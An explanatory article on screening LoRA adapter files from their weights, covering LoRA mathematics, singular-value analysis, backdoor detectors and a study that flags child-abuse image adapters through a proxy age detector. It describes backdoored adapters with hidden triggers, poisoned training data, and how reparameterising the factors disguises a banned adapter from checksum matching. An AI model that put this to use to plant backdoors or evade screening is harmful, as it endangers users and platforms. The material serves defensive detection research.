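# Auditing fine-tuned open-weight models when the reviewer sees only an adapter

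## What is in an adapter file, and what does a reviewer without the full model lack?

An open-weight model is a neural network whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Well-known examples include the language models Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google), and the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Many people who fine-tune these models publish only an adapter, a small file of trained weights that changes the behaviour of the original model (the base model) when a user loads the two together.

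Sharing only the adapter makes modified models harder to vet. A platform that hosts adapters, or a regulator that receives a complaint about one, often has the adapter but not the full model that people run. The reviewer will want to know who made the adapter, what they trained it on, which base model it belongs to and whether it hides behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

Hundreds of thousands of adapters are public. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public hub for open models, reported more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. A table hosted on the same site, *hf derivatives monthly*, counts the models that users have derived from those of the 20 most-modified makers. Its adapter counts add up to 225,716, or 53% of all the derivatives in the table. Of these adapters, 94,320 are for Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's, and 37,779 for the image generators of Black Forest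 Labs, the maker of FLUX. The full number is higher, since the table leaves out adapters for other makers' models and adapters on other sites. The table is undated. It lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives of all kinds, whereas a Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research lists 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. If the two counts use the same method, the table is roughly three months older than the report.

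Nearly all of these adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) sampled 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one technique for training adapters, and 20,509 of them (98.4%) mention LoRA. It also sampled 10,000 files from an external image-generation site and identified 7,485 as adapters, of which 95.0% were LoRAs. It calls these estimates imperfect, and the first relies on uploaders' descriptions of their own files. Still, the margin is wide enough that a reviewer who understands LoRA understands most adapters on these hubs. Hugging Face's software can also convert some other adapter types into LoRA. In a test on one image adapter, the converted file scored almost the same as the original on a measure of image similarity (0.694 against 0.702).

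### How LoRA works

A language model or image generator consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. At each step of its computation, the model multiplies a list of numbers by one of these matrices and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry in every matrix, so each fine-tuned version takes up as much space as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this storage problem for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that takes up 350 gigabytes.

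Their method freezes each original matrix W and learns a separate change to it. The change has to take a particular form, the product of two thin matrices called B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the maker of the adapter sets it far below d and k. The modified matrix is then

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that the maker also chooses. The added term, (α/r)BA, is the update, written ΔW. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero at first, and the modified model begins as an exact copy of the base. As training proceeds, A and B change and W does not.

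The adapter file is small because of the shape of the two matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in language models with about 7 billion weights, contains 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 update needs 4,096 × 16 numbers for each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each layer would need 128 of these updates, which together contain as many numbers as one original matrix. At two bytes per number, the file is about 34 megabytes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer and cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

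The LoRA paper hypothesized that a restriction this severe works because the change a trained model needs for a new task lies in only a few directions. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank is as high as 12,288. Thinking Machines Lab's later *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, but falls behind when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. A reviewer therefore has no reason to treat an adapter as a milder modification because the file is small, since on a modest dataset it can change the model as much as full retraining would.

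A user can run the adapter alongside the base model, or add each update to the matrix it modifies once and store the result as a merged model. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Anyone who has both the merged model and the adapter can subtract the updates to recover the base model.

### What the file records and what it leaves out

Most adapters on Hugging Face follow the format of the company's PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) library. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the library saves three files: the trained weights, a configuration file and a README that describes the adapter. The table lists what a reviewer finds in them.

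| Item | Where it appears | What a reviewer can check without the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices A and B | Weights file | Complete; these are the data themselves |
| Rank | Configuration | Must match the shapes of A and B |
| Which matrices the adapter modifies ("target modules") | Configuration, and the label on each matrix | The two must agree |
| Scaling constant α | Configuration only | Nothing in A or B confirms it |
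| Name and version of the base model | Configuration, where either may be empty | Only that A and B have plausible dimensions for it |
| Training data and purpose | README, if the maker wrote anything | No direct record |

A label in the weights file typically names the layer, the part of the layer and the factor, for example "layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight". A reviewer can tell from the labels alone which parts of the model the maker modified, for example only the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates words to one another).

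The scaling constant α deserves more care than it usually gets, because if the configuration gives the wrong value, a reviewer will find the update's directions correctly but misjudge its strength by a constant factor. With rank 16, the update is twice the product BA if α = 32 and equal to BA if α = 16. Two LoRA variants also change how the update is computed. rsLoRA scales the product differently, and DoRA stores an additional vector for each layer, so B and A no longer describe the whole change. The configuration has a setting for each variant.

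The documentation requires only two entries, the adapter type and the target modules, and recommends adding the rank and the name of the base model. The adapter loads without the README, which the library generates with only a few entries filled in. An uploader can therefore publish a working adapter file without saying where it came from.

Even when the configuration names a base model, the name does not prove which weights the adapter was trained on. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how the loading software reads the name, fetches the matching model and applies the adapter to it. Its sample configuration contains no checksum or other fingerprint of the base weights, and the version field is empty. If the publisher of the base model later replaces the weights under the same name, the adapter file will not show which version the adapter's maker used.

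The base model is the largest thing missing from an adapter file. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the example of a 6.3-megabyte LoRA weights file for a model with 350 million weights. The documentation also compares about 420 megabytes for the full version of BERT, an older language model, with about 260 kilobytes for an adapter of a type even smaller than LoRA. The file also lacks the maker's training examples and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation and that can change a model's behavior considerably. The PEFT library lets users load several adapters at once, and the file does not record which others the maker or the users combine with it. A reviewer who rebuilds the merged model has reconstructed one possible use of the adapter, which may not be the use that prompted the review.

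PEFT can save adapter weights in two formats, safetensors and an older "bin" format. The older format uses pickle, a Python utility that can execute code when a program opens the file. A reviewer who opens an unknown adapter in that format risks an attack unrelated to the model's behaviour, and should convert or open the file only on an isolated machine.

### Three cases of access and three tasks

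How much the missing base model matters depends on whether the reviewer can get it elsewhere. If the base model is public and the reviewer knows which one it is, they can download it, add the adapter's updates to rebuild the merged model, and then do anything that someone with the complete fine-tuned model could do. This is probably true for many adapters on public hubs, since their makers started from a public model and named it.

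In the file-only case, the base model is private, unknown or altered. For example, a company may fine-tune a public model internally and then train adapters on the result. If one of these adapters leaks, or a regulator obtains it alone, the reviewer has the updates but not the weight matrices they modify. Loading the adapter onto the public model may well produce a working model, but it can behave differently from the one in use.

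In the no-run case, the reviewer can obtain the base model, but running the merged model is unlawful or too expensive at the scale required. The clearest example of the legal obstacle is an adapter suspected of producing sexual images of children, because in many jurisdictions generating the images to test the adapter would itself be a crime. The law in this example concerns the output, so the reviewer may still be able to use the base model's weights in calculations, for instance to compare an update with the matrix it modifies. A reviewer in the file-only case cannot do this.

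*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which run the model on test inputs are too slow for a hub with thousands of adapters, but a large platform could run a fixed set of tests once. If the tests took ten minutes per adapter on one processor, the 225,716 adapters counted above would need about 37,600 hours, or 16 days on a hundred processors. A small platform could not do this, and neither would want to repeat it whenever the tests change. The paper also raises a more serious problem, which is that the reviewer often does not know what input to test. No fixed amount of computing guarantees that a search for an unknown input will succeed.

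Reviewers also have different goals, most of which fall under inspection, attribution or assessment. Inspecting an adapter means establishing what kind of change it contains: where it acts, how strongly, what its maker probably trained it on, and whether it shows signs of tampering. Attributing it means connecting the file with a base model and a maker. Assessing it means judging what the merged model will do in use and whether that is acceptable. A reviewer can begin inspection and attribution with the file alone, but assessment is much harder without the base model because the same update can produce different behaviour on different models.

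Weight-only screening means judging an adapter from its weights without running any model. It is the reviewer's only option in the file-only case and the main one in the no-run case. In the rebuildable case, the reviewer can use it as a first pass that takes little compute, then run the adapters that look suspicious.

### How to read an update

The individual numbers in A and B mean little by themselves. Weight-only methods usually begin with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra that rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

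ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part has an input direction v, which is the pattern it responds to, an output direction u, which is what it adds to the result, and a singular value σ, which is its strength. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) The SVD orders the parts from strongest to weakest. An update of rank 16 has at most sixteen parts. The output direction of the strongest part, u₁, is called the leading direction.

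For example, let B be the column (3, 4), let A be the row (0, 2), and take the scaling as 1. The update BA has the rows (0, 6) and (0, 8). Given an input (x₁, x₂), it adds 6x₂ to the first output and 8x₂ to the second, and ignores x₁. Since the rank is 1, the SVD has a single part, and its strength is the length of B times the length of A. B has length 5 (the square root of 9 + 16) and A has length 2, so the strength is 10. Dividing B and A by their lengths gives the output direction (0.6, 0.8) and the input direction (0, 1). The update therefore multiplies the input's second coordinate by 10 and adds the result to the output along (0.6, 0.8).

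Reversing the signs of both directions, to (−0.6, −0.8) and (0, −1), gives the same update, and software may return either version. Any method that compares the leading directions of two adapters has to allow for this.

The example also shows why a reviewer should not compare the raw matrices. Double B to (6, 8) and halve A to (0, 1). Every nonzero number in the file has changed, yet the product still has the rows (0, 6) and (0, 8), and the merged model is exactly the same. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, state the general rule. For any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the update unchanged, because R and its inverse cancel in the middle:

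(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

At rank 16, R has 256 entries, which an uploader can choose almost freely and separately for each modified matrix. Two adapters with identical effects can therefore look unrelated when a program compares their stored numbers. An uploader could use this to disguise a copy of a banned adapter in seconds, and a platform that recognises banned files by their checksum would miss the copy. The update ΔW does not depend on R, so a reviewer can compare two adapters' updates directly if they modify the same matrix of the same base model.

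Multiplying out B and A would, however, throw away the saving in size that makes LoRA attractive. The update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and an SVD of a matrix that large is slow to repeat across thousands of files. A method called QR factorisation avoids the problem, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe. It splits a tall, thin matrix into two factors: a matrix Q of the same shape, whose columns are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and a small square matrix R (unrelated to the R above). Applying it to B gives B = Q₁R₁, and applying it to A turned on its side gives Aᵀ = Q₂R₂. Substituting both into the product yields

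BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The expression in brackets is an r-by-r matrix, here 16 by 16. The outer factors Q₁ and Q₂ place its directions in the larger space without stretching them, so the small matrix has the same nonzero singular values as the full product. Multiplying these values by α/r gives the strengths of the update. The reviewer multiplies the small matrix's output directions by Q₁ to recover those of the update. In the two-by-two example, Q₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and R₁ is 5, while Q₂ is (0, 1) and R₂ is 2. The small matrix is the single number 5 × 2 = 10, which is the strength found above.

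According to Putterman and colleagues, the number of operations for this route is proportional to (n + m)r² for a matrix with n rows, m columns and rank r, compared with nmr for multiplying out the factors. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is about 2 million operations compared with 268 million, and the second figure excludes decomposing the full matrix. A reviewer can therefore screen a large collection of adapters on an ordinary computer, without the base model or a graphics processor.

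Singular values give only part of the information in an update. Putterman and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of one factor leaves every singular value unchanged but can completely change what the model does. In the example, replacing B with (−3, −4) gives an update that still has a singular value of 10 but pushes in the opposite direction. Singular values can show that an update is unusual, for instance because nearly all of its strength lies in one direction. To judge what the update does, a reviewer also needs the directions, or a classifier that takes the whole update as input.

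### Backdoors and the scoring of detectors

Much of the interest in weight-only screening comes from the threat of backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe a language-model adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the fragment "cf" occurs in the input, and otherwise behaves normally. A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, such as "Important update:". An attacker plants the backdoor by adding examples that pair the trigger with the desired response to the training data. In the researchers' own test adapters, such examples made up between 1% and 5% of the data.

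Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding a backdoor because the model behaves normally unless the tester happens to use the trigger. Testers cannot realistically try every possible trigger, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10 billion triggers of just two fragments. Weight-only screening looks attractive because the update must contain the backdoor whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. However, only experiments can show whether the backdoor leaves a recognisable mark in the weights.

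In these experiments, a detector gives each adapter a score, and a higher score means greater suspicion. Researchers fit the detector on a calibration set of adapters already known to be harmless or backdoored, and use the same set to choose a threshold above which the detector flags an adapter. They then test it on other adapters. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that the detector flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored adapter above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every backdoored adapter scores above every harmless one.

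Suppose three backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored adapter scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a backdoored and a harmless adapter, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored adapters and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three at the same false-positive rate. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but a platform has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting errors.

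Even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags across a public hub. If one in a thousand of the 225,716 adapters had a backdoor, a detector that caught all of them with a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag about 226 adapters and wrongly flag about 2,255. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The true share of backdoored adapters on the hubs is unknown. If it is lower than one in a thousand, the proportion of correct flags would be lower too, even with the same AUROC and false-positive rate.

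## Can a reviewer tell from the weights what an adapter was trained on?

A reviewer can often tell what an image generator's adapter was trained on if they have labelled adapters for the same base model to learn from. Results for language models are much weaker. As with the backdoor detectors described above, researchers train a classifier on some adapters and test it on others. The scores depend heavily on the classifier's input and on how closely the test adapters resemble the training ones.

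### Classifiers that take adapters as input

In 2024, Putterman and colleagues trained nearly 8,000 adapters and compared five classifiers on them. They had to deal with the problem described above, that the same update can appear in a file as many different pairs of B and A. Their main design, GL-net, solves it with a few extra multiplications. It multiplies B from the left by a learned matrix Φ with about 32 rows, multiplies A from the right by a learned matrix Ψ with about 32 columns, and then multiplies the two results together:

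(ΦB)(AΨ) = Φ(BA)Ψ

The right-hand side contains B and A only as the product BA, so the result is the same however the file factors the update into B and A. The result is also small, about 32 by 32 numbers for each modified matrix, and an ordinary neural network can take it as input.

Most of the adapters were for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers trained 3,900 of these, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and the classifiers predicted five yes-or-no attributes of that person. The researchers trained another 2,046 on different mixtures of ten kinds of image, and the classifiers predicted which kinds each mixture contained and how many images it had. The other 2,000 adapters were for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each was trained on some of 19 sources of science questions, and the classifiers predicted which ones. The table gives the share of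 correct predictions for four of the five classifiers.

| Input to the classifier | Celebrity attributes | Kinds of image | Number of images | Sources of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Singular values only | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| The full update BA | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% |

The classifier that read the raw matrices did no better than chance at identifying the kinds of image, so the choice of input matters. Singular values were the best guide to how many images the maker had used but revealed little about what the images showed, which makes sense because they leave out the update's directions. After training only on rank-4 adapters, GL-net predicted celebrity attributes well at most ranks up to 32, with a drop at rank 1. The classifier based on singular values did not generalize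 to other ranks.

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), Salama, Kahana and colleagues had already linked strength to the amount of training data. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of images, the smallest sets produced the largest singular values, which they attribute to the model overfitting faster on fewer images. Their method compares the singular values of each modified matrix with those of reference adapters, notes the dataset size of the closest match, and picks the size that comes up most often across matrices. It picked the right size 69.3% of the time for sets of one to six images, 86.1% among six sizes from 1 to 50, and 91.9% among five sizes from 1 to 1,000.

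In these tests the method picked from a fixed list of dataset sizes, so it had no correct option for an adapter trained on 37 images. Accuracy in the middle range also fell from 86.1% to 59.7% when the researchers added mirror images of the training pictures, a common way to enlarge a small dataset. A reviewer can treat the estimate as a rough indication of dataset size, but only if the reference adapters come from a similar training procedure.

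The more recent *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses the QR and SVD steps described earlier to put the update into a standard form before any learning starts. It then passes each part of the update (its two directions and its strength) to a Transformer, the network design behind most language models. On 10,177 celebrity adapters, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.896 across 40 attributes, almost the same as GL-net's 0.895. Its lead was clearer on 11,788 adapters that were each trained on a single photograph of a bird, where it scored 0.737 against 0.698. Without the QR and SVD steps, performance dropped close to that of classifiers that ignore the problem. A classifier fitted on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied unchanged to adapters for version 1.5 scored 0.892, compared with 0.893 for one fitted on version 1.5. A reviewer may therefore be able to reuse a classifier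 between closely related base models.

The same kind of encoding can make a collection of adapters searchable. *AutoLoRA* (2025) describes an encoder that turns an image adapter's weights into a list of numbers that a program can compare with a text description, which lets users search for adapters in words. Its training labels are captions of pictures the adapters produced, so someone has to run the adapters to train the encoder. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes an encoder trained without labels on a sample drawn from roughly 65,000 adapters, each of which reproduces one synthetic face. Such an encoder could group similar uploads, but a reviewer would still need some labelled examples to know what a group contains.

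### Why the output direction should carry the subject

The most detailed study of screening by subject is *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It looks for a way to identify adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without having to generate any. The method uses only the leading direction u₁ of each update.

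The reasoning starts from what an adapter has to do to add a subject to an image generator. At each matrix it must respond when the subject is wanted, and then push the result towards that subject. The simplest update that does both is

ΔW = γwaᵀ, which gives ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

Here x is the incoming list of numbers and a is the cue, the input pattern that calls for the subject. The number aᵀx is large when the cue is present. The update adds to the output in the direction w, and γ sets the overall strength. The two-by-two example in the previous section had this form, with w = (0.6, 0.8), a = (0, 1) and γ = 10. As in that example, the SVD has a single part, whose output direction is w. Making the adapter stronger or weaker changes γ but not w. Choosing a different trigger word changes a, but the adapter still has to add roughly the same w to produce the same subject.

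The paper's appendix explains why training should produce an update of roughly this shape. At each training step t, the matrix receives an input x_t and a correction to its output. If the corrections for one subject mostly point along a shared direction w, each one equals λ_t w plus a remainder, where λ_t is a number that varies from step to step. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, multiplies each correction by its input and adds up the results:

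ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E, with a = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …

The constant η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and E contains the remainders. The outputs share one direction, and the inputs average into a single cue.

LoRA then treats the two sides differently. Since B starts at zero and A starts at random values A₀, the first step changes only B and produces the update

B₁A₀ = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

The random matrix A₀ distorts the cue a but not w, so we would expect the output direction to carry more information about the subject than the input direction. On the study's main benchmark, output directions did score higher, with an AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.822 for input directions. Using both gave 0.977, no better than output directions alone.

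Real updates have more than one part, so u₁ is useful only if the strongest part is clearly stronger than the rest. Suppose it exceeds the second strongest by a gap g, and a disturbance of size ε, smaller than g, changes the update. By a standard result in matrix theory, the sine of the angle through which u₁ turns is at most ε/(g − ε). With strengths of 10 and 4, the gap is 6, and a disturbance of size 1 turns u₁ by at most about 12 degrees. If the two strengths are nearly equal, this limit doesn't help, because a small change can make a different direction the strongest.

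Africa and colleagues read 16 matrices from the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the text prompt influences the image. They find u₁ for each matrix by the QR route, align the signs so that different adapters are comparable, and join the 16 directions into one list of 12,480 numbers. The main classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the totals into a probability for each category. These steps don't require a graphics processor or the base model's weights, but training the reference adapters does require the base model.

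### How well the method works on harmless adapters

The main benchmark contains 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers trained 300 on faces from a known age group, 300 on genera of living things, 100 each on birds, scenes and objects, 47 on textures and 10 on satellite images of land. They randomly varied the rank, the learning rate and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising one training setup. They trained the classifier on four-fifths of the adapters and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every adapter had been tested.

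Across seven categories, the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.976, averaged over comparisons of each category with all the others. A method that runs each adapter on its base model scored about the same (0.986). With shuffled labels, the classifier's score fell to 0.50. On the harder task of naming the single right category, it was correct 76.1% of the time, averaged over categories. Its errors were mostly among birds, scenes, textures and genera, which all consist of detailed natural images.

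Each category in this benchmark comes from its own dataset, so a classifier might learn to recognise the dataset, for instance from its typical resolution or composition, rather than the subject. The researchers checked this with birds, which appear in two of the datasets. A detector that had learned from one source recognised adapters trained on birds from the other with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction, compared with 0.957 when it had learned from both. The subject does affect the weights, but 0.976 is probably too optimistic for adapters whose training images come from a new source. Some of the drop may be because the birds in one source were all woodpeckers.

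The age test avoids this problem because all 300 face adapters were trained on images from a single collection of AI-generated faces. The adapters differ in whether the faces look like children, youths or adults. A classifier separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar tests gave 0.987 for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 0.978 for FLUX.1-schnell.

The researchers also compared u₁ with other quantities that a reviewer could compute from the same matrices of the 957 adapters.

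| Input to the classifier | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest output directions | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading output direction, u₁ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per matrix | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of each update over its inputs | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) of each update | 16 | 0.850 |

Africa and colleagues conclude that an update's direction, not its magnitude, identifies the subject. The table supports a weaker claim. Directions identify the subject best, but 128 singular values, which contain no directions, come within 0.02 of u₁. This is possibly because the source datasets differ in how varied their images are, which would affect the magnitude of the updates as well as their direction.

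The evidence that u₁ does not simply record the training setup is more convincing. Classifiers that tried to predict the rank, learning rate and optimiser from u₁ scored 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, all close to chance. Replacing the training images' real captions with random ones also made no meaningful difference, with an AUROC of 1.00 for random captions and 0.99 for real ones. The method reached about 0.87 with three reference adapters per category and about 0.97 with 80, so a platform could build a detector for a new subject from fairly few examples.

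Most adapters that a detector for one property examines will have nothing to do with that property. The researchers therefore applied the age detector to 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land. The average probability for the most likely of the three age groups was 0.367, compared with 0.333 for a uniform guess. None of the 627 adapters received a probability above 0.7, the threshold for a confident error. The SDXL version also made no confident errors on 627 adapters, and the original detector made none on 100 adapters trained on people without an age label.

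Zero errors in 627 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. That would mean up to about 180 wrong flags in a collection the size of the 37,779 adapters counted earlier for the makers of FLUX. The real number could be higher or lower, because public adapters are more varied than a handful of research datasets.

### Noise, compression and hidden triggers

An uploader might alter an adapter to avoid detection, or for ordinary reasons such as saving space. Africa and colleagues fitted the age detector on unaltered adapters and then tested it on altered ones. Its AUROC without alterations was 0.992. Multiplying all the updates by 4 or by 0.25 made no difference, as expected mathematically, and neither did storing each number in 8 bits. Storing them in 4 bits lowered the AUROC to 0.990. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered it to 0.985, and noise twice as large lowered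 it to 0.971. The noise probably had little effect because it spreads over thousands of directions, so little of it falls along the one direction that the detector reads.

None of these alterations targets u₁ specifically. The paper mentions two other moderately effective evasion techniques but withholds the details, so the small losses in the table do not show what a determined uploader could achieve.

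A more ordinary difficulty is that users often blend two adapters into one file. The blend's leading direction, u₁, then reflects the stronger adapter, and the weaker one's subject may still appear in the images even though u₁ no longer shows it. Reading several directions instead of one reduces this problem, as long as the weaker subject shows up in one of them. The three-direction version of the detector was also slightly more accurate on the main benchmark.

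The researchers also tested adapters with hidden behavior. They trained 60 adapters to produce faces of a particular age group only when the prompt contained a rare trigger phrase, and added harmless images to the training data so that the adapters would otherwise behave normally. They trained another 60 to produce the same age groups without a trigger. The AUROC for age was 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and averaged 0.83 for those with one. The hidden adapters scored 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths, which implies about 0.85 for adults.

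The right baseline for these AUROC scores is 0.5, which is what a random score would get however many groups there are. The study's own test with shuffled labels gave 0.50. The paper instead uses 0.33, the probability of guessing the right age group out of three. Against 0.5, the result for children is still strong, but the result for youths is modest. All of these figures are rough because the study had only 60 hidden adapters in three groups.

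The classifier separated hidden from open adapters perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. This may not show that it can detect triggers, because the hidden adapters had also learned from the added harmless images, and the classifier may have responded to those.

In another test, the researchers used faces as the unwanted material and mixed them, without a trigger, into the training images of adapters about something else. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the images, the classifier distinguished these adapters from those trained without faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. By 50%, it separated the two groups perfectly.

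### From a lawful proxy to abuse material

Researchers could not train or test adapters that produce abuse material, so they used proxy supervision, which means fitting a detector on a lawful property related to the unlawful one. They chose the apparent age of the people in the training images. A safety team could build such a detector without handling illegal images, then apply it to real uploads.

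In one test of the step from proxy to target, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% child, and applied a detector that had not been trained on mixtures. The detector generally assigned a higher probability to "child" when an adapter's training images included a larger share of child faces. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. The probability passed 0.5 when about 55% of the images showed children.

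This shows that the detector responds gradually to the property it was built for, but not that it works on abuse material, because every mixture lies between two kinds of adapter it was trained on. Because of where the midpoint falls, an adapter for which children make up a third of the training images would usually fall on the adult side. A platform that wants to catch such cases would need to lower the threshold and accept more wrong flags.

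The larger difficulty is that the illegal material combines children with sexual content, and the age detector covers only the first. An adapter trained on lawful pictures of children, for instance to illustrate a children's book, should score high on it, and an adapter for adult pornography should score low. A platform could build a second detector for sexual content from lawful adult material and look for adapters that score high on both, but the study did not test this. Each of its subject adapters held a single concept, so it did not measure how two concepts learned together share the leading direction. They might merge into one direction that neither detector recognises, or one might displace the other from the leading direction.

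The benchmark also differs in other ways from the adapters on a public hub. All the faces in the age test were synthetic and came from one collection, and the fall in the bird test suggests that a detector may lose accuracy on images from elsewhere. Each base model needs its own detector, because the number and size of the matrices differ between models. The tests of noise, mixtures and triggers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which accounted for only 4.0% of the adapters in the researchers' own survey of a large hosting platform.

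They also did not examine changes to the text encoder, the separate component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. An adapter that modified only this component would contain no weights the detector can use. The same is true of an adapter that modifies only parts of the image network outside cross-attention, but a reviewer can use directions from those parts instead. In a small test with 120 adapters and four categories, directions from the network's feed-forward and projection matrices scored 0.998, the same as directions from cross-attention.

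A high score from such a detector is therefore a reason to examine an adapter more closely, not evidence that it produces illegal images. The score could still help a platform decide which of thousands of adapters to examine first, since platforms have few other lawful ways to choose. An organisation with legal authority to hold real harmful adapters still needs to test the method on them. Africa and colleagues hope that law-enforcement and trust-and-safety partners will evaluate it in more realistic settings.

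### What has worked for language models

No experiment on language models has matched the results of the age test. Putterman and colleagues' best classifier identified the sources of an adapter's training text with 62.5% accuracy, only 11 points above the classifier that used the raw matrices. Han and colleagues trained 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each on a single short text from a set labelled with 28 emotions. Their method predicted the emotions with an AUROC of 0.61, and the other classifiers scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Training on a single text is an extreme case, but the bird adapters were also trained on a single image each, and the score for those was 0.74.

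*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) reports the clearest test of whether a language adapter's weights reveal its topic, though it is also the smallest. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets covering medicine, computer code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. A classifier then predicted each adapter's topic from its weights. Both adapters from the dataset being tested were left out when fitting the classifier, so for a medical dataset, the only medical examples came from other datasets. The classifier named the right topic for 41.7% of the adapters, compared with 20% for guessing.

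Because the two adapters from each dataset are not independent, Rane also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole datasets. The resulting 95% interval, 19.4% to 63.9%, includes chance, and Rane does not treat the result as established. Classifiers that used the running model's internal values or its generated text did better, at 61% and 64%.

The exact dataset was much easier to identify from the weights. Given one adapter from each dataset, the classifier matched the other to its dataset every time, where guessing would succeed 5.6% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 100% when Rane added a third adapter per dataset, trained on a new sample of the same data. This explains an early mistake in Rane's topic test. A pilot version gave 100% accuracy, but a check with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was recognising datasets it had already seen and had learned nothing general about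 topics. Any study that puts adapters from the same dataset in both the training and test sets can make the same mistake, and this objection partly applies to the benchmark of 957 image adapters.

Rane's classifier used 48 numbers that describe the size of the updates and how that size is distributed over the layers, but not the updates' directions. These size measures shift when the rank changes. In a follow-up with ten adapters of rank 8 or 64, the classifier named three topics correctly and labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. Rane suggests trying directions next, and the results on image generators give some reason to expect an improvement. But two of the classifiers mentioned above, the one that read the full update for Qwen2 and the one for Llama, already had access to the directions in language adapters, and their scores were still low. A language adapter's training data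 may leave a less concentrated mark because a text dataset teaches a format, a tone and a range of topics at once, while each image adapter in these experiments learned one subject.

A language adapter's performance can be predicted from its weights. Putterman and colleagues predicted the accuracy of their Qwen2 adapters on a set of science questions with an R² of 0.987, where 1 is perfect, and singular values alone gave 0.983. The adapters differed in their training settings as well as their data, so the predictions probably reflected how strongly each one had been trained. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and actual accuracy in a similar test on Llama.

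Han and colleagues also tried to find language adapters trained for the same task. They built a pool of 1,296 adapters for four tasks, used other adapters as search queries, and scored the top ten results on a scale where 100 means every result is relevant. They had trained their encoder only on adapters for an easy set of science questions. It scored 99 for the harder version of those questions, 88 for programming, 51 for yes-or-no reading questions, and 25 for school mathematics. Random results would also score about 25, because each task makes up about a quarter of the pool.

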